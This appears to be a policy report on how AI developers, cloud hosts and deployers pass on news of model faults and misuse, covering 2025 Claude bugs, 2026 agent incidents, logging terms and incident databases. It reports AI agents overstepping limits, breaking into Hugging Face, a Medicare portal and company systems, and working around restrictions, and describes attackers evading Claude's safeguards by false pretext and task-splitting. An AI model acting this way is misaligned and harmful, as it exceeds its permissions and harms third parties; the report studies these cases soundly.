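The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug sometimes put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third interfered with how the model picks its next word. Both began in the last week of August and affected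 various Claude models, including Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5.

How much the failure affected deployers depended heavily on the route they used. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not reach either host. Even on Anthropic's own service, the average is a little misleading, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first one. Most customers therefore saw nothing wrong, while a few got repeated bad answers.

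InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users found the fault. Their complaints began in August and looked at first like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had few examples to study because Anthropic's privacy rules stop them from freely reading conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules are reasonable, but they kept the developer, which ran the servers, from seeing many of the bad answers its deployers had received.

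Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and posted details on its status page at 00:15 UTC on 9 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) preserves the notices. The first described two bugs, gave start and end dates for each, named the affected models and thanked users for their reports. The first bug had begun 35 days before that notice and had become much worse 11 days before it. On 12 September Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3, so a deployer using Opus 3 that had checked on the 9th would have wrongly concluded that its model was unaffected.

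The notices list Anthropic's own website, developer platform, API and coding tool as affected, but not Bedrock or Vertex AI. The omission is defensible because so few requests were misrouted on those two platforms. But Anthropic described the misrouting as fixed on 9 September, and it continued on Vertex AI at a very low rate until the 16th. Deployers that used Claude through a cloud host had to wait for the post-mortem to learn that the problem had affected their platform.

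Anthropic afterwards announced more sensitive tests, tests that run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints. These changes should help it find faults sooner, but they do not commit it to telling customers sooner once it suspects a fault.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in March and April 2026. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not match, and Anthropic took about six weeks to explain them. It had resolved all three by 20 April and reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation. The API was unaffected, but deployers also learned this only at the end.

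Developers have a reason to wait before telling deployers about a possible fault. In most weeks, people complain that a model has got worse, and often nothing has changed. If a developer sent out a notice every time, customers would soon ignore them. This argument is strongest for early August, when Anthropic had a few vague complaints and a fault in fewer than one request in a hundred. It is much weaker for the first week of September, when Anthropic took the complaints seriously enough to open an incident. A short message at that point, saying which models were under suspicion, would have had little downside.

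### What a deployer can do about it

The most obvious response to a faulty version is to go back to the previous one. This works if the fault arrived with the new version and the old one is still available, although the deployer has to test its product again because instructions written for one version may work differently with another. Going back would not have worked for the Claude bugs because working and faulty servers were both running the same Sonnet 4, so a deployer that had pinned its version was as exposed as one that had not. Moving to Bedrock would have helped a great deal, since the worst hour on Anthropic's own service was nearly 90 times as bad as Bedrock's peak. But Anthropic published that comparison only on 17 September, when deployers had hardly any reason left to move.

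Another option is to add safeguards around the model. The pharmacy could intercept any message that names two medicines and pass it to a pharmacist. It could set this up in an afternoon without the developer's help, but some customers would have to wait for answers to harmless questions. The filter would also miss misspellings and any brand names not on its list. Sycophancy is harder to filter because no particular word identifies it, but changing the model's instructions can reduce it, as OpenAI found on that Sunday night. OpenAI could make that change for everyone on ChatGPT. Deployers that reach a model through an API write their own instructions, so the developer would have to tell each of them about the change.

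Suspending the product is the safest choice, and sometimes it causes little disruption. The pharmacy's customers, for example, can telephone instead. A hospital whose doctors have stopped typing their own notes would find suspension harder, and will probably want firm evidence before it turns the system off.

Deployers may also have to review past outputs, because a bad summary stays in a patient's file after the developer repairs the server. Customers could use the dates in Anthropic's notice of 9 September to identify which of Claude's outputs might be defective, provided they had kept them. By then, a deployer that deleted its logs after 30 days had already lost those from the first few days of August.

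Some deployers run a fixed set of test questions every day to detect faults themselves. These tests are useful for catching a sudden, large change such as GPT-4o's new personality, but they can miss a small, intermittent fault. At the initial rate of 0.8%, there was about a 45% chance that none of 100 independent questions would go to the wrong servers (0.992^100 ≈ 0.45), and an answer from the wrong server might still look good. The developer is much better able to detect such a fault because it can compare servers and add up complaints from many customers.

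### The agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, several developers had to notify organisations that had no part in deploying their models. In each case, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) had entered the organisation's systems or sent it false information while working for the developer or its contractor.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When the affected party heard | When the public heard |
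|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | From 11 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | By 24 September |
| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May | No date given | Before 18 September; no date given | 18 September |
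| Anthropic's Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's Claude filed 20 US visa applications | May and August | No date given | By 9 October; no date given | 9 October |

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said the company would contact any affected partners and customers directly. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its models were behind the breach.

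OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. When a security incident opened on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not have the full picture and did not see the significance of what the team had noticed, and the tests resumed. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the managers knew about the testers' doubts and launched the model anyway.

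Once OpenAI made the connection, it moved quickly. It published preliminary findings on 21 July, then added and clarified details a week later, including that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, whose owners it was notifying (OpenAI, 2026). It also reported flaws in JFrog's software to JFrog, which it had first notified by 8 July. This was ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and it seems to have worked normally. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that all this was more than US state law required.

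The Australian case went much less well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises almost 100 pages of emails and texts released by the government. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, but did not write to Services Australia, the agency in charge, for another 29 days.

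OpenAI then sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until the daily check. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the email nine days after it was sent, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Officials also worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. In the end the government made the announcement, which Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

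OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that OpenAI regretted not sharing preliminary findings before it finished its internal investigation. The Hugging Face case suggests that sharing findings early is practical. In that case, OpenAI's first account was incomplete, but it corrected the gaps in public and nobody seems to have been worse off.

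Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems in May, during tests run by a contractor called Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes a Google executive saying that the company "ensured the three entities were made aware", which leaves open who told them and when. Google said the companies suffered no damage. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had until then been among the last big developers without a public lapse of this kind. Fischer and Presta say that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

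The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which models including Claude Opus 4.7 acted against real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

The false tip came from a different exercise, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as though it might have information. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They still objected to the delay, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives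 as two months. The delay was 81 days by the dates in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and most of it passed before Anthropic detected anything in late September. Hoefer also reports that the visa applications were incomplete and that the State Department never processed them.

Once the developer knew of the incident, it took a day or two to notify Hugging Face, one or two weeks to notify the Philadelphia police and at least 29 days to notify Services Australia. Hugging Face had already gone public and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI knew. Developers may give notice faster when someone else is likely to find out, but three cases are very few, and the Hugging Face intrusion was also by far the most serious, which is a good reason to give notice quickly.

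### Customers of the same models

These dates may not show how soon a deployer would hear about a failure. Deployers would be easier to notify than the outsiders were, because a developer has a contract with its direct customers and an address for each of them, and would not need to use a public tip-off inbox. But the failure would probably be harder to detect. In the 2026 cases, the developers or their contractors were running the agents and had records to search, and OpenAI still took nearly eight weeks to document the Medicare breach. When a deployer runs the agent through Bedrock or on its own computers, the developer may have no records.

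The outsiders had also experienced a specific incident, which deployers often have not. OpenAI could tell Services Australia which server its agent had entered and on what date. It could tell a deployer only that a model has shown a tendency to do this sort of thing, which is less urgent for any one customer but relevant to thousands.

That information would have been useful to many companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were commercial products, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion alongside an unreleased research model. Yet no separate notice to the companies building on these models is publicly known. Some may have been sent privately, especially to large customers. OpenAI said publicly that the July events had not affected customer data or how its products worked or whether they were available. If so, the usual breach clause did not entitle its customers to notice,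 even though this was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

The agents in several of these tests ran without the safeguards that commercial products have, so a developer could reply that the news was irrelevant to customers. That is a fair point about the Hugging Face intrusion, though deployers might still want to know how much they rely on those safeguards. It is less convincing for the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was filling in forms on websites, much as it might for a deployer. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

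Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. That should improve later models, but a deployer that keeps its product on an existing version will not benefit until it switches. An insurer using Haiku 4.5 to submit claims forms could have added a human check before each submission if it had known there was a reason to. It could have learned this from Anthropic's public report on 9 October or from the newspapers the next day, twelve weeks after the false tip and about five months after the first visa application.

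## Whether misuse seen by deployers reaches developers

Developers also depend on deployers for information, especially about misuse. A developer can look for misuse on its own interface and often finds it without help. Elsewhere, it may see none of the traffic, so it learns of misuse only if someone else reports it. Companies' published terms seldom require such reports, and no published study has measured how often they are made.

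In the pharmacy case, the person who seemed to be planning to drug somebody's drink had spread the questions over several evenings and two assistants. The pharmacy could block this person or call the police without telling the developer. Whether the developer finds out anyway depends on how the pharmacy accesses the model.

### Detection on the developer's own interface

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers usually check traffic in several stages. Fast filters screen each prompt and answer, and slower, more expensive classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag. Periodically, other software searches the stored logs for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. A question about tasteless sedatives might get past the filters, since nurses and crime novelists also ask such things. A search of the logs could pick up similar questions asked over several evenings, but only if the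 developer has logs and can tell that one person asked all the questions.

Some deployers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. The rule was aimed at deployers with these contracts, and it also covered those that used the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the rule in September after companies complained that they could not easily use the models with sensitive information.

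Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's systems can scan them for misuse. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys and have software do all the reviewing. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn. Until they get access, eligible customers have zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so Anthropic has no stored logs from them to search.

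The new arrangement may also change who first sees a sign of misuse. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the view that the person reviewing the data "needs to be one of their own", meaning the customer's. If customers get this, Anthropic's software will flag a conversation, an employee of the deployer will read it, and Anthropic may depend on that employee to find out what it was about.

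Even with full logs, the developer sees one customer, the pharmacy, sending thousands of questions, and cannot tell that six of them came from the same person. OpenAI addresses this with a safety identifier, a string that the deployer attaches to each request to represent one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to create it by hashing a username or email address, which means scrambling it so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many developers, can also send such identifiers to Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

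OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. They would also work poorly for the pharmacy, whose website probably lets anyone ask about a delivery without logging in. OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for people who have not logged in, so the same person could look like a new visitor every evening. Linking the pharmacy's visitor to the recipe assistant's user would be even harder, because both companies would have to hash the same email address in the same way and OpenAI would have to compare identifiers across its customers.

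OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when deployers use identifiers for their end users, OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the rest of the organisation. Deployers can also have OpenAI's warnings and deactivation notices about a particular identifier sent to the staff who investigate abuse. OpenAI therefore now has a fairly well-developed way to alert deployers to misuse. Deployers that notice a safety or security issue are asked to report it through OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure programme, which is an odd place to report a user who may be planning to poison someone.

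### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft pass on

When a model runs on a cloud host, the host's own staff and software may check for misuse. The table shows the arrangements under current terms, excluding customers with special retention agreements.

| Route | Who looks for misuse | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's own interface | The developer | The traffic itself, which it may or may not store |
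| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No prompts or outputs |
| "Advanced AI" models on Google Cloud | Google and the developer | Whatever its own detection tools find in the logs |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Content that the automatic safeguards flag |
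| Downloaded weights | The deployer, if anyone | Nothing, unless somebody sends it |

For three days in June 2026, Anthropic received traffic from Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and let its staff review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed with Amazon. On 12 June, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive, which was unrelated to privacy complaints.

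AWS now labels that sharing setting "legacy", and its own employees, rather than the developer's, do any human review. This is still better than no human review.

When Amazon's systems find a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask about its use, and may suspend the customer's access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. If Amazon finds apparent child sexual abuse material in images, it may also report it to the US clearing house for such cases or another authority. Amazon's description of the process does not mention telling the model's developer, though it may do so privately. A developer that made human review a condition of sale would presumably want to know what the reviewers found, if only in summary. But a deployer reading the public terms has no reason to assume that Anthropic or OpenAI knows about a case that Amazon knows about.

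Whether reports of misuse reach the developer matters most when someone moves between routes to its models. If Anthropic bans a hacker from its own interface, the same person can try a product that runs on Amazon Bedrock. If Amazon then suspends that product's account, the person can move to another deployer on Google Cloud. Each company may have handled its own case properly without knowing about the others. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm, and they leave open how companies should divide the monitoring.

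Google's arrangement is the most promising of the three for catching such people, because both Google and the developer can run detection tools on the same logs. Microsoft's arrangement depends on the model, so a deployer that moved its product from GPT to Claude on Foundry would change who investigates its users, and its staff might not realise.

### Models that anyone can download

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because developers cannot easily observe incidents with open-weight models. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would probably hear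 of it from a security company or the news.

The share of business use that now escapes developers in this way is hard to estimate. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that open-source models made up 11% of large companies' use of language models, down from 19% a year earlier. At about the same time, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, found that open-weight models handled roughly a third of its traffic. The two figures cover very different customers, and OpenRouter cannot see the use of models that companies run on their own machines. Both figures are also a year old, and this market changes quickly.

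Businesses often modify AI models before using them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that these changes can increase risk, intentionally or accidentally, by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the company making one may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk, so each has information the other needs. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require some of those who modify models to report incidents, but they worry about the burden because there are so many of them and some are individuals.

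A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output, could in principle let a developer recognise its model without seeing the traffic. NVIDIA says that its models add one as they generate output. This could help with a fake photograph circulating online if the person who made it used NVIDIA's software as supplied. Someone who runs the model with their own software can often leave the watermark out, and people planning serious harm have good reason to. A watermark also doesn't help with a private conversation, because the developer never sees the output.

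### Rules that require notice and rules that invite it

Usage policies describe at length what deployers and their customers must not do, but include much less about reporting violations to the developer.

OpenAI asks deployers to use its disclosure programme but does not require it. It also advises them to give their own users an easy way to complain and to have a person read the complaints, but it does not say that deployers must pass any of them on. Anthropic's usage policy in late 2025 asked people to email its safety team if they found harmful outputs. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models made a similar request, beginning with "please", and gave separate addresses for reporting dangerous content, security bugs and violations of the policy.

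Many popular open-weight models come with licences that contain no clause about misuse or incidents. Alibaba released Qwen 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both standard software licences that let people use the model for almost anything.

The big companies' standard terms come closest to requiring reports of misuse in their clauses on unauthorised use. Google Cloud's terms have required customers to notify Google promptly of any unauthorised use they become aware of. This plainly covers a thief who steals a pharmacy's password and runs up a bill. It probably does not cover a visitor who uses the pharmacy's assistant in the ordinary way to plan a poisoning, since the pharmacy provided the assistant for visitors to use. Any notice would also go to Google, which has no stated duty to forward it to the model's developer.

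Large customers may have agreed to report more in private contracts. European law also requires some deployers to notify the supplier of a high-risk system, but most signs of misuse would not trigger that duty because nobody has been harmed yet.

### What researchers have counted

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite under Yan's name, found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI cloud incidents. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. The study used hundreds of thousands of records from Microsoft's internal incident system, dating from June 2020 to February 2024.

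The large gap has believable explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from tools for other kinds of software. Of these monitors' alarms, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. But staff had to transfer 14.3% of human-reported incidents between teams, compared with about 9% of those that monitors caught.

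But the study is about reliability and contains little evidence about misuse. Of the severe incidents examined in detail, about 85% were slow or failed services and failed deployments. Only 3.8% involved a malfunctioning content filter, and that includes filters that blocked harmless requests. The "people" in the headline figure include both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, so the figure doesn't show that deployers raised 38.3% of the alarms. It also counts only what reached Microsoft, which hosted the models. OpenAI, which made many of them, may have heard about more or fewer of the incidents. The figure does support the narrower claim that a company relying only on its monitors will miss many problems. Chen and colleagues observe that users are often the ones who notice a model's bad answers.

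Sidhu and colleagues looked at developers' promises instead. Their survey of 11 safety frameworks recorded which companies mention each monitoring practice, including these three:

| Practice | Companies that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Monitoring of users | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
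| Downstream attribution | Microsoft, NVIDIA |

The two companies with a tick for downstream attribution, or tracing an output back to its model, received it for quite different measures. NVIDIA's entry is based on its watermarks, while Microsoft's seems to be based on monitoring tools that it offers customers for their own AI products. Those tools may help a deployer notice misuse, but the deployer still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

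A company without a tick for a practice may still follow it. Anthropic has no tick for monitoring users, although it has caught and banned many. Meta has no tick for reporting channels, although its Llama policy listed several addresses for reports. The ticks also do not indicate whether a practice works.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. On average, the companies earned 25% of the available points for data on how people use their models, 29% for the models' impact and 43% for monitoring after release. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for monitoring. The monitoring questions include whether the developer rewards people for finding bugs, offers ways to send feedback and discloses cases of misuse, but none asks how much developers hear from deployers.

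IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, said they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and what for. IBM still scored 80% on usage data, and Writer scored 100%. A company earns credit on the index if it says it lacks a piece of information and names whoever has it, so a high score can mean that a developer is open about how little it knows. Developers that do not know what their models are used for in a given product are unlikely to know who is abusing that product.

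Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of more than 150 documents about 13 companies. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists all 13, including Microsoft and Cohere, which declined to take part in the transparency index. Partnership on AI found moderate progress among the leading companies in reporting incidents and policy violations, and limited progress among the rest. Developers publish figures on child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse "remains unknown". Partnership on AI also found that developers put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other kinds of safety.

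In their threat reports, developers describe particular cases of misuse and sometimes say how the investigation started. For instance, OpenAI credited research by Microsoft when it banned a group of accounts linked to an Iranian influence campaign in August 2024. That lead came from professional investigators who had already published their findings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published a count of cases that began with a tip from a deployer. Without that count and the total number of misuse signals deployers see, nobody can calculate what share of those signals reaches developers.

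### An espionage campaign and a teddy bear

Two cases from November 2025 show how differently developers can learn of incidents. In the first, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Its members told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that each looked innocent.

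Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, its staff worked out the campaign's extent, closed accounts as they identified them, and contacted affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic could do this because it ran the service and could look at many requests together.

If the group had instead used another company's coding assistant, built on Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would have received none of the traffic. Amazon did not keep logs of Claude traffic at the time, and its filters might have passed each innocent-looking task. The company that made the assistant would have had the best chance of spotting the pattern, but it might have been a start-up with no security team. The case is strong evidence that developers can catch sophisticated misuse on their own service, but it is not evidence about whether deployers pass on what they see, because no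 deployer was involved.

The second case concerned Kumma, a talking teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and was made by FoloToy. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys and found that the bear would say where to find knives, explain how to light a match and discuss sexual practices in detail. After the group published its results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy took its products off sale for a safety review and began selling the bear again within weeks.

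OpenAI's systems may well have processed conversations like these before the consumer group made the problem public. But an explanation of how to light a match is alarming only if a small child has asked for it, and a filter that processes only the text may not detect that the conversation is with a teddy bear. FoloToy knew who its customers were. It could have run the consumer group's tests before selling any bears, and it had much more reason to do so than the group did.

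The bear was a deployer's own product going wrong, while the campaign was deliberate abuse by outsiders. That difference affects how willing a company would be to report the problem. A deployer that catches a spy can present itself as a victim that acted responsibly, but FoloToy would have had to tell its supplier that its own product was breaking the supplier's rules.

### Why a deployer might say nothing

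The most common reason deployers don't report misuse to the developer is that they can deal with it alone. The pharmacy can block a visitor in a few minutes. Writing to the developer takes longer and mainly benefits other companies' customers, such as the users of the recipe assistant. The developer may therefore never learn of the misuse, even if the deployer isn't trying to hide it.

Privacy is the objection with the best evidence, because companies have acted on it. When Bedrock began sending Fable traffic to Anthropic, InfoQ reported that deployers in regulated industries would have to amend their data contracts and reconsider their legal basis for using the model. One commenter's healthcare organisation had the agreement with Amazon that US law requires for sharing patient data, but had no such agreement with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the change a "deal breaker". These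 are individual comments, but wider pushback led Anthropic to redesign its rules within three months.

However, those companies were objecting to handing over all of their traffic. Privacy is a good reason to limit the detail in a notice about one suspicious person, but a much weaker reason to withhold the notice, since it need not include anything the person wrote. The pharmacy could tell the developer that someone had asked about hard-to-detect sedatives on four evenings, give the times and the identifier, and wait to be asked for more. Some privacy risk would remain, since the developer might be able to find the conversation from the times alone, and the pharmacy's lawyers might reasonably want to check first.

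How much a deployer risks revealing trade secrets by reporting misuse depends on how it accesses the model. A deployer that uses the developer's own interface has already shown the developer its instructions and its customers' questions, so it reveals little more by pointing to a few of them. A deployer on Bedrock may have chosen it to keep these things from the developer. Chris Farris, a security researcher quoted by InfoQ, described Bedrock's value as being "the neutral place between companies and model providers". Deployers have more reason for secrecy when they compete with the developer. A company that sells a coding assistant built on Claude competes with Claude Code, and it will not be eager to tell Anthropic how its product works or which customers are giving it trouble.

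Fear of losing access is harder to measure, because a company that stays silent for this reason won't say so. Companies have reason to fear this. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock, and FoloToy lost OpenAI's service within days of the consumer group's findings. Losing access could put a small company out of business if its only product runs on one model. OpenAI was surely right to act quickly when children were involved, but another toy maker that finds a similar fault in its product might decide it is safer to fix it without reporting it.

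Safety identifiers remove some of this fear, since OpenAI can block a bad user without blocking the deployer, but they don't help a deployer whose own product is at fault. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Microsoft accepts anonymous messages through its portal for security researchers. Anonymity would protect a nervous deployer but make it difficult for Microsoft to ask for the logs. In its advice to deployers, OpenAI urges them to submit safety issues but does not say whether a company that reports a problem with its own product will keep its access while it fixes the problem.

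## What AI incident databases record and whom they inform

Several organisations collect accounts of AI incidents, so a developer may be able to read about its model's failures even if its deployers tell it nothing. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM); and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository.

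All three rely on incidents that somebody has already made public. If the pharmacy apologised privately to the customer on warfarin and the incident was never made public, none of them would record it.

### How an incident gets in

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published source, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. An editor then attaches the source to an existing incident or writes up a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to confirm that there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The editor writes a description of about 500 characters and fills in separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, whoever suffered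 the harm, and the systems involved.

The warfarin case would pass this test if the family went to a newspaper. The version in which a pharmacist catches the mistake would also pass in principle, because the pharmacist is outside the AI system. If the customer ignored the answer, editors would usually treat the case as a product error. They also normally leave out degraded performance with no documented consequences, which would exclude most of what deployers experienced during the three Claude bugs of 2025.

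AIM uses software for nearly all of its collection and classification of incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write each entry's summary and fill in details such as harm type, severity and country. The OECD says in one place that this produces about 10 entries a day and in another about 30. It does not independently verify what the articles say.

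AIM collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. This can split coverage of an incident if the developer is named later. OpenAI said its models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, so AIM could have recorded the articles naming OpenAI separately from those about the intrusion.

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public-interest resource. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. People submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which requires their real name and links to trustworthy coverage. Reviewers check each case against the repository's criteria.

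The AIID started as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 1,200 for October 2025, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,460 for a few months later. Many incidents have several sources, and *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the number of sources at 6,173 in May 2026. AIM is about ten times the size of the AIID, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The latest available count for AIAAIC, from September 2024, is 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*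 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

### What a developer could learn from an entry

| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Listed with the product, if a source identifies it | Not among the fields the OECD lists | Optional question about the system's name |
| Developer and deployer | Separate fields | Not among the fields the OECD lists | One question on the form covers both |
| Step for telling either company | None in the editors' guide | None in the published method | None on the form |

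The AIID has the most useful fields for a developer, but editors can fill them in only if a source gives the facts. One of Atherton and McGregor's worked examples is an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in the bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. Law firms seldom train their own models, so the tool was very probably built on another company's model.

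An editor following the guide would enter the firm as the deployer, list the parties to the case among those harmed, and use the filing date as the incident date. If nobody had disclosed the tool, the editor would put it under a general label such as "AI-assisted legal drafting systems" rather than guess the developer. Atherton and McGregor warn against inferring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from a law firm's list of clients.

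A developer could learn from such an entry that AI-written errors had got through a big firm's checks and into court. If the developer sells to lawyers, that might be reason enough to test how often its model invents citations. The entry would not show whether the model was the developer's own, which version the firm used, or whether the mistake began in the model or in software that searches for cases. The developer could look for Sullivan & Cromwell among its customers and ask, but the firm would not be listed there if it had bought the tool from a legal-software company.

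The talking teddy bear was easier to trace because published accounts identified both FoloToy and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an editor could fill in every field from them. But by then OpenAI could read the same accounts. Databases built from published sources will rarely inform a developer before the sources do. They are more useful for finding patterns, such as several pharmacies' assistants making the same mistake about the same drugs.

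### Gaps and distortions in the records

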